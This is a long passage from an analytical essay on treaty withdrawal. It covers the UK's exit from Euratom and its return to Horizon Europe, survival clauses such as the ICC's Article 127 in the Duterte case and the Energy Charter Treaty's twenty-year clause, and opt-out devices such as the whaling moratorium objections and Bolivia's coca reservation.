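In January 2017 Leech and Cowen feared that the cooperation agreements alone might take more than two years. This proved slightly too pessimistic, as Canada's parliament approved the last of the new agreements 30 days before the exit date. The ONR finished a three-month trial of its system in March 2019. The Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy's *Report to Parliament on the Government's Progress on the UK's Exit* (2019) stated that the industry could operate "with certainty in all situations".

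The Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy was assessing its own performance, and its claim needs some qualification. A later edition of its *Report to Parliament* (2019) describes the ONR as only beginning to build a system as effective as Euratom's, with the end of 2020 as its target. If the United Kingdom had left in March 2019, it would also have had no cooperation agreement with Euratom itself, although it had new agreements for trade with Canada and Australia.

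The United Kingdom's exit was delayed for reasons unrelated to nuclear policy. Parliament repeatedly rejected the Withdrawal Agreement, and the other EU members agreed to move the exit date to 12 April 2019, then to 31 October, and finally to 31 January 2020. Article 50 requires unanimity for an extension, so any one of them could have forced the United Kingdom out on the earlier date. The extensions are therefore weak evidence of how much time the nuclear preparations needed, though the Office for Nuclear Regulation used the delay to improve its safeguards system.

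On 31 January 2020 the United Kingdom left Euratom and entered a transition period that lasted until the end of the year. During a transition, unlike a notice period, the state has already left and has no vote, but most of the old rules and benefits continue. Morgan Lewis' *Update on Status of US-UK 123 Agreement Regarding Nuclear Trade* (2020) explains, for example, that the American agreement with Euratom went on covering the United Kingdom until 31 December 2020. Article 50 does not guarantee a transition, and the United Kingdom had one only because the Withdrawal Agreement provided for it.

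The two sides negotiated the missing agreement during those eleven months and signed it the day before the transition ended. According to the European Commission's *Agreement for cooperation on the safe and peaceful uses of nuclear energy*, it covers trade in nuclear material and technology, safety, waste and medical isotopes, and keeps the United Kingdom in the European systems that give early warning of radiation accidents. ANS's *New year brings into force a new U.K.-EU nuclear pact* (2021) reports that the agreement lasts for an initial thirty years and then renews automatically every ten years.

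The ONR took over as safeguards regulator at 11 p.m. on 31 December 2020 (ONR, 2020). The Arms Control Association's *UK Finalizes New Safeguards* (2021) reports that the new IAEA agreements came into force the same day and that the IAEA ended the old three-way agreement. There was no gap in inspections. In its first year, the ONR carried out numerous checks and arranged many visits by IAEA inspectors (ONR, 2022).

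The United Kingdom took 45 months from giving notice to operating independently of Euratom. About 23 months were enough for its agreements with distant partners. Its agreement with Euratom came much later, chiefly because the two sides left it until after the exit, not because nuclear cooperation was hard to settle. Britain also had an experienced regulator, friendly suppliers and no need to prove that it was not seeking a bomb. Two years would seem short for a country without these advantages.

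### The wait for Horizon Europe

The arrangements for research took longer to settle. The government had hoped to avoid any break at JET, and on 27 March 2019, two days before the original exit date, it signed a contract extension with the Commission that funded the machine until the end of 2020, whatever happened in the wider talks. It also promised to cover grants that British researchers had won from Euratom if the country left without a deal. In its reports to Parliament that year, the business department said it preferred "association" for both Euratom research and ITER. Under association, a country outside the EU pays to take part in a research programme on nearly the same terms as members.

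Under the trade deal of December 2020, the United Kingdom was to associate to Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme for 2021 to 2027, and to Euratom's research programme. It would also join Fusion for Energy, the body that supplies Europe's share of ITER. World Nuclear News' *UK and Euratom sign Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* reports that British companies were to take part in Fusion for Energy's work on the same terms as EU companies.

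But both sides still had to sign the association agreement, and the Commission refused. In 2021 the British government had threatened to suspend parts of the Northern Ireland Protocol, which set the customs rules for the island of Ireland, and the research commissioner, Mariya Gabriel, eventually admitted that this dispute was the reason for the delay. The British government accused the EU of breaching the trade deal, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy*, but no tribunal ruled on the accusation.

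Science|Business' *It's official* (2023) describes how the wait did damage even though the British government paid for grants in the meantime. UK participation in the programme halved, and British winners of European Research Council grants had to choose between moving to the EU to keep the award and staying for a domestic substitute. Universities UK judges in *Realising our potential* (2026) that the uncertainty offset the stability the government's guarantee provided.

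The UK and the EU settled the Northern Ireland dispute in February 2023, then argued about money for another six months because the UK did not want to pay for years in which its scientists had been excluded.

### The price of coming back

The deal of 7 September 2023 brought the United Kingdom into Horizon Europe and Copernicus, the EU's earth observation programme, from 1 January 2024. The European Commission's *EU-UK relations* (2023) puts the average British contribution to both programmes at almost €2.6 billion a year. The United Kingdom pays nothing for 2021 to 2023, and it receives compensation if it pays in 16 per cent more than its researchers win. On a payment of €2 billion into Horizon Europe in a year, for example, it would receive compensation if its researchers won less than about €1.72 billion.

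These terms are easier than those CERN offers late joiners, who must help pay for existing machines. A research programme that awards grants each year has less to offer a country that joins late, and the grants for 2021 to 2023 had already gone to others.

The United Kingdom did not, however, return to the European fusion programmes. The UK government's *UK joins Horizon Europe under a new bespoke deal* (2023) presents this as a choice that suited the British fusion industry, with up to £650 million for a national programme until 2027. The Commission attributed the decision to the United Kingdom's own assessment that its industry's long absence from Euratom and ITER "cannot be reversed".

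The two accounts are compatible, but the Commission's explains more. The UK had wanted to associate with both in 2019. What changed was that its companies then spent more than two and a half years outside while ITER's construction continued. University scientists missed a few rounds of grants in that time, but companies that supply parts to a single machine may have lost most of the available work, and no contribution to the EU budget would bring that back. The industry's enthusiasm for the national programme was probably sincere too, since the £650 million was to be spent in the UK.

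The United Kingdom owed ITER no exit payment, because Euratom and not its member states is the party to the ITER Agreement.

By 2026 the two fusion programmes had diverged further. In March the Commission announced €222 million for fusion research in 2026 and 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU gives €330m to advance fusion energy, nuclear medicine breakthroughs*. The United Kingdom was designing its own prototype power plant, STEP. RTTNews' *US, UK To Sign Agreement On Fusion Energy And AI* (2026) puts the British government's total investment in fusion at a record £2.5 billion. In September the United Kingdom turned to the United States for new agreements on fusion computing and regulation.

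The European Commission finds that British participation in Horizon Europe is improving in basic science but is lower in the parts of the programme devoted to industry and innovation, and blames this partly on the years of uncertainty. The association ends with the programme in 2027, so the United Kingdom, unlike a member state, will have to negotiate access again for the 2028 to 2034 programme. The Brussels Times' *EU members' Horizon Europe plan reveals dual-use focus, simplified funding rules* reports that EU governments agreed only a partial negotiating position on that programme in June 2026.

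Association does not restore Britain's vote in the EU institutions that set the budget and pass the rules; only membership would. The Standard's *Britain, EU clinch food and youth deals ahead of 'brainstorm' on future ties* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said Britain should consider rejoining the EU as one of its options. He does not expect to go much beyond the November 2026 agreements before the next election, due by mid-2029. A returning member has to apply like any other candidate, under Article 49 of the EU treaty, and needs every existing member's consent. Article 106a of the Euratom Treaty applies the same procedure to Euratom.

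## Obligations that outlast membership

The United Kingdom has left Euratom but is still responsible for British spent fuel in EU countries, because it accepted that duty in the Withdrawal Agreement. Most departing states negotiate no such agreement, so their remaining obligations depend on general international law and on any survival clause in the treaty they have left.

### The default rule

Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that leaves a treaty no longer has to perform it, but any right, obligation or legal situation already created by carrying out the treaty remains, unless the treaty or the parties provide otherwise. Suppose a treaty requires dues every January and inspections on demand. A state that leaves in June without having paid still owes that year's dues and remains responsible for having refused inspectors in March. It may refuse inspections in July, and it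 owes no dues for the following year.

The rule is harder to apply when a duty builds up over several years, as Canada's emissions cap did under the Kyoto Protocol. It also protects only states. According to the International Law Commission's 1966 commentary, the rule does not deal with the "vested interests" of individuals, so drafters who want to protect people or companies after a state leaves need a survival clause.

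Article 43 adds that a departing state must keep obeying any rule that binds it independently of the treaty. A state that left the Geneva Conventions still could not lawfully torture prisoners, because customary law forbids torture. But customary law consists mostly of general prohibitions and rarely obliges a state to admit inspectors, pay into a fund or accept the rulings of a particular court, so these duties normally end with membership.

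A treaty's rules can also survive in national law, as Helfer's South African example showed, because a government that can leave a treaty on its own authority usually still needs the legislature to repeal the statute that implements it. Some legislatures write the statute to lapse if the treaty ends, as the United States Congress did when it implemented the free trade agreement with South Korea.

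### Past conduct: the Philippines and the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court's treaty has a survival clause in Article 127. A former member keeps the obligations that arose while it belonged, including unpaid dues, and must continue to cooperate with investigations that began before it left. Withdrawal also does not affect "any matter which was already under consideration by the Court" before the member left. Whether the court could try Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, depended on the meaning of those words.

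The Philippines joined the International Criminal Court on 1 November 2011. Rodrigo Duterte became president in 2016 and began a "war on drugs" in which police and unidentified gunmen killed thousands of people. On 8 February 2018 the court's prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, announced a preliminary examination to decide whether to ask the judges for permission to investigate. The Philippines gave notice of withdrawal 37 days later and left on 17 March 2019. Bensouda requested permission in May 2021, more than two years after the exit, and the judges granted it that September.

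Duterte's lawyers argued that this was too late. The court's appeal judges ruled against him on 22 April 2026, by four votes to one. The ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (2026) distinguishes between having jurisdiction and exercising it. The court acquires jurisdiction over crimes in a country when the country joins, but exercises it only later, for instance when the prosecutor opens an investigation. The judges held that the country must normally still be a member when the court acts, rejecting the prosecution's argument that membership at the time of the crimes was enough.

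The judges then treated Article 127 as preserving the court's power over matters already before it. The majority held that a preliminary examination is such a matter, and that "the Court" in this clause includes the prosecutor's office as well as the judges. The defence pointed out that the French text uses "affaires", which suggests formal cases. The majority preferred the reading that better served the treaty's aim of ending impunity. On the defence's reading, a government could escape the court's jurisdiction by giving notice as soon as it learned that the prosecutor was looking into its crimes.

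Lordkipanidze (2026), in *Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judge Gocha Lordkipanidze*, agreed that the country must normally still be a member but thought a preliminary examination too informal to count. In his view, the judges must authorise an investigation before the withdrawal takes effect, and the year of notice gives the prosecutor enough time to request one. The judges had met this deadline with Burundi, authorising an investigation in October 2017, two days before it left.

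The majority has the better reading of "any matter" because the phrase is broad. The dissent also has a practical weakness, because the departing government controls much of the evidence and could prolong an examination beyond a year. But the majority is less convincing in claiming that its reading gives states a "clear timeline". The judgment requires an examination to begin before the exit takes effect but sets no deadline for finishing it. Duterte's lawyer, Nicholas Kaufman, complained in a statement carried by GMA News that an investigation could now open "even twenty years down the line". The judges could address his complaint by requiring prosecutors to finish such examinations within a reasonable time, but they have not done so.

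The ICC's *Situation in the Philippines* (2026) records that judges unanimously confirmed three counts of crimes against humanity on 23 April, the day after the appeal ruling, and later found Duterte fit to stand trial. AFP's *Duterte pleads not guilty at start of blockbuster ICC trial* (2026) reports that the trial opened on 30 November and that he denied all the charges.

The International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for Rodrigo Duterte covers killings up to 16 March 2019, the day before the Philippines left. Duterte remained president until June 2022, but because of the withdrawal the court cannot try him for killings in those last three years.

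Duterte's transfer to The Hague also did not result from the survival clause. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, had often disputed the ICC's jurisdiction, but the breakdown of his alliance with the Duterte family gave him a political reason to act, and his government arrested Duterte in March 2025. It is doubtful that the treaty required the arrest. Article 127 obliges a former member to cooperate with investigations that began before its exit. This one began afterwards, unless the preliminary examination counts as part of it. The Philippine Supreme Court had said in 2021 that the country still had to accept the ICC's jurisdiction over crimes from its time as a member, as Ochoa (2026) notes in *A Not So Clean Break*. A Philippine statute of 2009 also allows the government to surrender suspects to an international court, so Marcos had the legal means to hand Duterte over.

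Burundi clearly has a duty to cooperate, because the court's investigation began before the country's withdrawal took effect, but its government is hostile to the court. No suspect from Burundi has stood trial in The Hague, although the country whose duty is doubtful has produced a defendant. Ochoa writes that killings, disappearances and torture have continued in Burundi with almost total impunity.

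The Council of Europe, the parent organisation of the European Court of Human Rights, expelled Russia on 16 March 2022, a day after Russia announced that it would leave. Russia remained bound by the European Convention on Human Rights until 16 September 2022, and the court still rules on what Russia did before then. In July 2025 it held Russia responsible for shooting down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in 2014. But under a law passed in June 2022, Russia does not carry out judgments that became final after 15 March of that year. The rulings give victims an official finding and a claim to compensation, but Russia has so far not paid them.

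### Past investment: the Energy Charter Treaty

The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 protects foreign companies that invest in energy. If a government treats an investor unfairly or takes its property without compensation, the investor can bring a claim before a panel of arbitrators. After five years in the treaty, a member may give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect a year later. For another twenty years, the treaty still protects investments made before the member left.

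Huikuri and Shim (2024), in *Never Let Me Go*, use this clause as an example of an exit rule stricter than the Paris Agreement's, though it is strict in a different way. Unlike a state in a lock-in period, a state that has left the energy treaty owes nothing to anyone who invests after it leaves, but it can lose claims brought by earlier investors long after it has given up its vote.

Italy left the treaty on 1 January 2016, but the treaty protects existing investments there until 2036. One belonged to Rockhopper, a British company that wanted to produce oil from the Ombrina Mare field in the Adriatic. Local people had campaigned against the project, and in December 2015 Italy's parliament banned new oil and gas production within twelve nautical miles of the coast. The government refused Rockhopper's application for a production licence a few weeks later, after Italy had left. In August 2022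 the arbitrators nevertheless ordered Italy to pay about €190 million plus interest.

A review committee annulled the award in June 2025 because the panel had not been properly constituted. The committee did not base its decision on the twenty-year clause, and the rules allow Rockhopper to bring its claim again. The case shows that a former member can face a large claim over a decision it made after leaving, but not that it will have to pay.

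Other European governments left later, mainly because they feared claims against their climate policies. France, Germany and Poland had left by the end of 2023, and the EU itself left in June 2025. Much of that risk would have remained under the twenty-year clause, so in June 2024 the EU and every member state except Hungary agreed on a text declaring that the clause does not apply among themselves and never did. The text builds on a 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that an investor from one EU country may not use the treaty to bring a claim against another EU country.

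The legal argument for this step is respectable. Under the Vienna Convention, some parties to a treaty may change it among themselves if the change does not affect the other parties' rights or defeat the treaty's purpose. Twenty-three EU members also set a precedent in 2020 when they agreed to end the investment treaties between them, including the survival clauses. Investors reply that they invested because the treaty guaranteed twenty years of protection, and that governments cannot cancel that guarantee afterwards. Their argument is strongest where a claim is already under way. Most arbitrators have also refused to accept that the EU court's ruling deprives them of jurisdiction.

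Even if the agreement is valid, only investors from other EU countries lose their protection under it. Companies from Japan or Switzerland keep theirs, and so does the British company Rockhopper, now that the United Kingdom is outside the EU.

Investors have a better means of enforcement than the International Criminal Court. Arbitrators heard Rockhopper's claim under a World Bank convention, and its more than 150 member states must treat awards made under it like final judgments of their own courts. A company can therefore pursue a government's commercial property abroad. Investors with unpaid awards against Spain have done this, and Australia's highest court ruled in their favour in 2023. Spain was still a member of the energy treaty when they won those awards, but investors could use the same method against a former member.

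### Supplied nuclear technology

A country that leaves the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may still have reactors and fuel that it obtained by promising to use them peacefully. To help prevent the country from using them to make weapons, the supplier can reserve a right to take them back, and inspections can continue for as long as the items exist.

Since 1978, American law has required nuclear cooperation agreements to include two terms that protect what the United States supplies. If a country without recognised nuclear-weapon status explodes a nuclear device or ends its inspection agreement with the IAEA, the United States may demand the return of the material and equipment it supplied and any plutonium produced with them. The recipient must also guarantee inspections of these items even if the cooperation agreement ends. These terms are binding because they form part of a treaty between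 the two countries.

The standard inspection agreement under the NPT covers all of a country's nuclear material but lasts only while the country is a party to the treaty. A supplier can insist, as a fallback, on an older type of agreement that covers particular items and does not depend on NPT membership, so that inspections of those items continue if the country withdraws.

No supplier has recovered anything from a state that left the NPT. North Korea is the only possible test case, and it had no American reactors. It had a Soviet research reactor, which an item-specific inspection agreement had covered since 1977, but North Korea has admitted no inspectors since 2009. A reactor would also be difficult to take back because it is too radioactive to ship after running for some years, and nobody can remove its fuel without the government's permission or an invasion. The American agreement with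 India also obliges the United States to pay the market price for whatever it takes back.

Several governments have tried to turn these bilateral terms into a general rule, but none of their proposals became binding. In 2008, according to Ford, the United States and South Korea called on all states to end nuclear cooperation with any country that left the NPT, and on the Security Council to keep inspections going there. Germany wanted a former party's nuclear material restricted to peaceful uses.

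Security Council Resolution 1887, adopted unanimously in September 2009, comes closest to a general rule. It "encourages" suppliers to demand a right of return as a condition of nuclear exports, and "urges" them to demand that inspections continue if the recipient ends its agreement with the IAEA. This wording creates no obligation, and Ford describes the resolution as non-binding. The Council also promised to address any notice of withdrawal from the NPT without delay, and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving, as Article 70 already provided.

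Pierre Goldschmidt, who was in charge of the IAEA's inspections when North Korea announced its exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, went further in 2020, proposing that the UN Security Council settle the consequences of withdrawal in advance. He accepted that nobody could deny states the right to leave, but wanted a binding resolution that would apply to every country. The IAEA would get wider powers wherever it found a breach of the inspection rules. Plants that can make bomb fuel would remain under inspection permanently, and a country that left could not use previously inspected material for weapons. The resolution would also define a notice of withdrawal as a threat to peace, which would give the Council grounds for sanctions. A milder version would apply this definition only to countries that the IAEA had already found in breach.

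Acting early would let governments agree on the rule before they knew which country it would affect, although the permanent members of the Security Council can already guess. Russia and China have protected North Korea and Iran in the Council, and Ford sees little chance that they would vote for a general rule. He proposes that willing governments act without the Council. They would insist on return clauses in their own supply contracts, treat a refusal as a warning sign, and pass laws that automatically impose sanctions when a country leaves the NPT while in breach of it.

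| Device | Binding on a former member | Record against states that left |
|---|---|---|
| International Criminal Court, Article 127 | Yes | Duterte is on trial after his own country arrested him; no trial from Burundi |
| European Convention on Human Rights | Yes, for conduct before the exit | Judgments against Russia, which does not carry them out |
| Energy Charter Treaty, twenty-year clause | Yes, though EU members deny that it applies among themselves | An award against Italy, annulled in 2025 |
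| American right of return | Yes, under each cooperation agreement | Never used against a state that left the NPT |
| Inspections on particular items | Yes, where an agreement exists | North Korea keeps inspectors out |
| Resolution 1887 on return and inspections | No | None |
| Goldschmidt's proposals | No; the Council has not adopted them | None |

### Whether survival clauses keep states in

Supporters of survival clauses argue that these clauses deter withdrawal by removing what a state would gain from it. Whether this works depends on why the state wants to leave. A survival clause can stop a government from escaping liabilities it has already incurred, but usually leaves it free to act differently in future.

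Canada's exit from the Kyoto Protocol, just before its emissions target fell due, is the best case for clauses that hold former parties to their obligations for the years they were members. Kyoto had no such clause. With one, Canada would have lost most of the legal advantage of leaving. It might still have left for political reasons, but it could not have used withdrawal to avoid being assessed against its target.

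The Philippines is evidence against the argument, because Article 127 was already in the treaty when Duterte's government gave notice in 2018, and it did not stop the government from leaving. But the clause's wording was uncertain until the court settled it in 2026, so the government could reasonably hope that the judges would read it narrowly. Now that they have read it broadly, a leader already under examination has less to gain from withdrawal, so the next such case will be a fairer test.

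Investment treaties provide many more cases. Huikuri and Shim count 176 occasions between 1995 and 2021 on which one state unilaterally ended a bilateral investment treaty, 75 of them by India. Such treaties commonly protect existing investments for ten years or more after termination, but the prospect of continuing claims did not stop these governments from leaving. A possible reason is that the biggest international benefit of ending a treaty, according to Huikuri and Shim, is freedom from claims by new investors, which a survival clause does not take away. The count excludes governments that decided to stay, so survival clauses may still have deterred some of them from leaving.

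A state that wants nuclear weapons would leave the treaty almost entirely to be free of future obligations. A supplier's right to have its reactors or fuel returned could still reduce what the state gains by leaving, if the weapons programme depended on them. It would have much less effect on Iran, which built its own enrichment plants with designs and parts from the black market.

Survival clauses can also be hard to enforce. They need either a former member that cooperates or an outsider that can compel it, and a state that has left in anger is unlikely to cooperate. Of the devices in the table, only the energy treaty's clause lets private parties collect money without the former member's help. A duty to pay is easier to enforce after exit if the state has property abroad, and easier still if it has paid a deposit in advance. A duty to admit inspectors is much harder to enforce because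 the state must perform it on its own territory.

Survival clauses may also make members leave sooner. Under the Energy Charter Treaty, the twenty years of continued protection for foreign investments start only when the state leaves. A government that leaves in 2037 instead of 2027 is exposed to claims until 2057 instead of 2047, and the protection also covers everything that foreigners invested during the extra ten years. A government that expects to leave eventually therefore has a reason to leave now. Under the International Criminal Court's clause, a leader who expects an investigation also has a reason to act early, because the country has to be out before the prosecutor opens an examination. A party to ITER can avoid the decommissioning bill by leaving before the reactor operates.

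Nobody has proved that this incentive caused any particular exit, and the European governments that left the energy treaty had enough other reasons. Drafters can weaken the incentive by counting the protection period from the date of each investment rather than from the date of exit. A power station built in 2020 would then be protected until 2040 whether the state left in 2027, in 2037 or not at all. The state would gain nothing on that investment by leaving early, although it could still avoid obligations to later investors.

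## Opting out of a rule instead of leaving

Governments often object to one rule of a treaty but accept the rest. Withdrawal is a poor remedy because, as Helfer notes, it normally applies to the whole treaty unless the text allows partial withdrawal. An opt-out lets a state refuse one rule or amendment while keeping its membership, its vote and its other duties.

### Reservations, objections and negotiated opt-outs

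A reservation is a state's declaration, made when it joins a treaty, that a particular provision will not apply to it or will apply only in a changed form. The Vienna Convention prohibits a reservation if the treaty forbids reservations or if the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Because reservations are made on joining, a member that comes to oppose a rule years later cannot use one to opt out.

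Objection procedures apply to rules that members adopt after a state has joined a treaty. The treaty lets a majority pass a new rule and gives each government a fixed time to object, and the rule binds any government that does not object in that time.

A negotiated opt-out is a written exemption that the other members grant to a named state. In June 1992 Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union. The other governments then agreed that Denmark could stay out of the single currency and joint defence, among other things, and Danish voters approved the treaty in May 1993. Denmark gave up the defence opt-out in 2022.

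| Device | When a state can use it | Whether other members can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation | On joining | Sometimes, by a vote or by enough objections |
| Objection | Within a set time after members adopt a rule | No |
| Negotiated opt-out | Whenever the others agree | Yes, by refusing to agree |
| Withdrawal | Whenever the exit clause allows | Normally no |

### The whaling convention's objection procedure

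The International Whaling Commission, in which each member government has one vote, sets catch limits by amending the Schedule, a rulebook attached to the 1946 whaling convention. An amendment needs three quarters of the votes cast. Article V, in the Centre for International Law's *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), then lays down these steps:

1. The Commission notifies every member of the amendment, which takes effect after 90 days if nobody objects.
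2. If any government objects within the 90 days, the amendment takes effect for nobody for another 90 days.
3. Any other government may object during those extra 90 days, or within 30 days of the last objection received in them, if that is later.
4. The amendment then binds every member that has not objected. An objector remains exempt until it withdraws its objection.

For example, if the last objection arrived on day 170, the other members could still object until day 200. Objections received after day 180 do not extend the deadline again, so the process cannot run much beyond 210 days.

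Letters reproduced by the Marine Mammal Commission, an American government agency, give 5 October 1965 as the first deadline for one set of amendments. The Soviet Union and Japan objected, which delayed the change for every member until 3 January 1966. An objection delays only the rule it names. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The Above-Mentioned Convention* records that when Australia objected to a rule on sperm whales in 1951, the other amendments took effect on 18 November as planned.

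The extra time makes sense because whaling fleets compete. If a government accepts a lower catch limit and its rival refuses, it loses catch and may save few whales, so it will want to reconsider. The convention's withdrawal clause similarly gives the other members a month to respond when one gives notice, so that they can leave on the same 30 June.

### Norway, Japan and Iceland

In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted by 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. Its *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018) records that Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected in time. The ban, usually called the moratorium, came into force for all other members on 3 February 1983. Peru withdrew its objection that July. Russia still maintains the Soviet objection but does not hunt whales commercially.

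Norway has kept its objection and remained a member. It also objected to a rule that classified its main stock of minke whales as protected, because either rule alone would have stopped the hunt. It resumed commercial whaling in 1993. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 1998-1* (1998) criticizes Norway for raising its quota again despite three earlier calls to stop. Norway could lawfully ignore these calls because such resolutions are only recommendations. Its quota for 2026 is 1,641 minke whales, according to *NGOs condemn Norway's increased whale quota*, though it usually takes far fewer than its quota allows.

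Japan withdrew its objection in stages in 1987 and 1988, after the United States threatened its fishing rights in American waters. It could not object again, because the time limit had passed years before. Instead it hunted under Article VIII, which lets each government issue permits to kill whales for research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as research. In September 2018 the Commission rejected a Japanese proposal to reopen commercial whaling, and Japan gave notice of withdrawal in December. It left on 30 June 2019 and stopped hunting in the Antarctic, because only members can issue research permits under the convention. It has since hunted commercially in its own waters, where it authorised a catch of up to 412 whales in 2026, according to WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026).

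Iceland voted against the moratorium, but its parliament decided by a single vote not to object. It left the convention in 1992 and helped found a rival body, the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission. In 2001 it tried to rejoin with a reservation against the moratorium. The members decided by 19 votes to 18 that they had the power to rule on the reservation, according to the International Whaling Commission's *2001 Annual Meeting* (2001), and let Iceland attend only as an observer. When the next annual meeting upheld this decision by 25 votes to 20, Iceland walked out. In its *Statement by Iceland* (2002), the Government of Iceland argues that depositing its papers had made it a member automatically.

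The International Whaling Commission accepted Iceland by 19 votes to 18 at a special meeting in October 2002 (International Whaling Commission, 2002). Sweden had voted in favour but then called its vote an "unfortunate mistake" (*On thin ice*, Down To Earth, 2002). Iceland had promised not to allow commercial whaling before 2006, and resumed it that year.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *International Convention for the regulation of whaling* shows that nineteen governments objected to Iceland's reservation to the whaling moratorium. Portugal pointed out that Iceland had been a member in 1982 and could have used the objection procedure then. Italy, Mexico and New Zealand refused to treat Iceland as a party at all. Sweden accepted it as a party but maintained that the moratorium bound it. Iceland replied that under the Vienna Convention, when a state objects to a reservation but accepts the other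 state as a party, the disputed rule does not apply between the two.

Norway argued that the October vote had settled the question for everyone, because the Vienna Convention lets an organisation decide on reservations to its own founding treaty. This is the strongest of the legal arguments, although the vote was close and one supporter regretted it. The political objection is harder to dismiss. A campaigner quoted in Greenpeace's *We want to be part of your club* asked what would stop other countries from leaving and rejoining without the rules they disliked. No other whaling country is known to have done so, but Bolivia did the same with a drug treaty.

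### Bolivia and the coca leaf

The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs required its parties to abolish the chewing of coca leaf within 25 years. Bolivia joined in 1976 without a reservation, although chewing the leaf is a common and ancient practice there. In 2009 it proposed deleting the ban, but the United States and other governments blocked the amendment. Bolivia gave notice of withdrawal in June 2011 and left on 1 January 2012. It then applied to rejoin with a reservation permitting traditional uses of coca in its territory.

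The other parties could have blocked Bolivia's reservation under Article 50 of the drug convention if a third of them had objected within twelve months. Fifteen objected, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia, but more than sixty objections were needed. Bolivia became a party again on 10 February 2013.

This test favours the returning state because silence counts as acceptance, and most governments had little reason to start a dispute over coca chewing. Bolivia still took a risk, because if enough parties had objected, it would have had to accept the ban or stay outside the system of drug control.

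### Rejecting changes to the health regulations

The International Health Regulations set out how countries must report and respond to disease outbreaks. Members of the WHO adopt amendments at their annual assembly, and each amendment binds every state that does not reject it in time. On 1 June 2024, the assembly adopted a large set of amendments, including one that created a new level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency". The WHO notified governments on 19 September, and they had ten months to reject the changes.

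The United States rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. It had already given a year's notice that it was leaving the World Health Organization (WHO), but said the amendments would otherwise bind it regardless of its withdrawal. It objected that they would give the WHO influence over American health policy. The WHO replied that it has no power to order lockdowns or any other national measure.

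The amendments came into force for most other countries on 19 September 2025. Unlike an objection under the whaling convention, the American rejection did not delay them for anyone else or give other governments more time to reconsider.

### The Montreal Protocol's binding adjustments

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members can tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers by adopting an "adjustment". If they try and fail to reach consensus, they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the developed ones. The adjustment binds every member six months after the depositary circulates it, and no member may object. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The protocol also forbids reservations.

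In 1990 the members used this procedure to turn a planned 50 per cent cut in CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, into a complete phase-out by 2000. Two years later they brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries. They have always agreed on adjustments by consensus, but a government that holds out knows the others could outvote it.

A state outvoted under the Montreal Protocol can still leave on a year's notice once the controls have applied to it for four years, but none has. Members restrict trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, a common fund pays many of the developing countries' costs, and industry has found substitutes. Complying is therefore easier than leaving, so the protocol can work without an opt-out.

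### Whether opt-outs save membership

An opt-out adds to the insurance that an exit clause offers, because a state can limit its losses without leaving the treaty. Norway and Japan are the best evidence that opt-outs keep states in. Both objected to the whaling moratorium. Norway kept its objection and stayed, while Japan withdrew its objection and eventually left. But Japan remained a member for 32 years after it began to withdraw its objection, and research permits let it keep whaling for most of that time.

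Iceland and Bolivia left partly because they could not opt out of a rule while they were members, and they returned only because they could attach reservations. A right to opt out late might have prevented these exits, but it would also have made every rule less secure.

Other states have left despite having opt-outs. The United Kingdom had stayed out of the euro and the EU's border-free area, and the United States had rejected the health amendments, but each government objected to the organisation itself. An opt-out can satisfy a state only if its complaint concerns a rule that the treaty can function without.

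Critics of opt-outs reply that membership is worth little if the opt-out covers the rule that mattered. Helfer cites a similar warning that states may abuse clauses letting them temporarily suspend their duties, until the treaty becomes irrelevant. A fishing dispute shows how an opt-out can undermine a rule. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization, which sets quotas off eastern Canada, limited the 1995 catch of Greenland halibut to 27,000 tonnes and gave the European Union 3,400 of them. The EU objected and set itself a quota of 18,630 tonnes. If the other members had also caught their full shares, the total would have been about 42,000 tonnes, over 50% above the limit, so the limit no longer protected the fish. Canada seized a Spanish trawler that March, and the two sides then negotiated a new division. Both remained members throughout the dispute.

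The moratorium on whaling has held up better. Statista's *Whaling no end in sight* reports that the number of whales killed fell by 82 per cent, from 6,718 in 1986 to 1,213 in 2023, even though the later figure includes catches under objections and reservations and by non-members. Weak demand explains some of the fall. According to WAMC, Japan's consumption of whale meat has dropped from around 200,000 tons a year in the 1960s to roughly 5,000. Iceland called off its 2024 and 2025 hunts partly because they would have been unprofitable, according to The Straits Times' *Iceland kills first whales since 2023, resuming commercial hunt* (2026). Its government now plans to introduce a bill in February 2027 for a permanent ban.

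A member exempt from a rule also keeps its vote on that rule. Norway can help block changes to the moratorium that would bind other members, or support members who want to lift it. Those members still lack the votes. Kessler (2026) reports in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* that supporters of a resolution to reopen the way to commercial whaling dropped it on the last day of the Commission's latest meeting.

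### When one opt-out defeats the treaty

Whether an opt-out defeats a treaty's purpose depends partly on how much harm the exempt state can do alone. The Norwegian government counts more than 100,000 minke whales in the North Atlantic, so Norway would catch less than 1.7 per cent of them even if it filled its 2026 quota. The EU's halibut quota, by contrast, was more than two thirds of what the whole fishery was supposed to yield.

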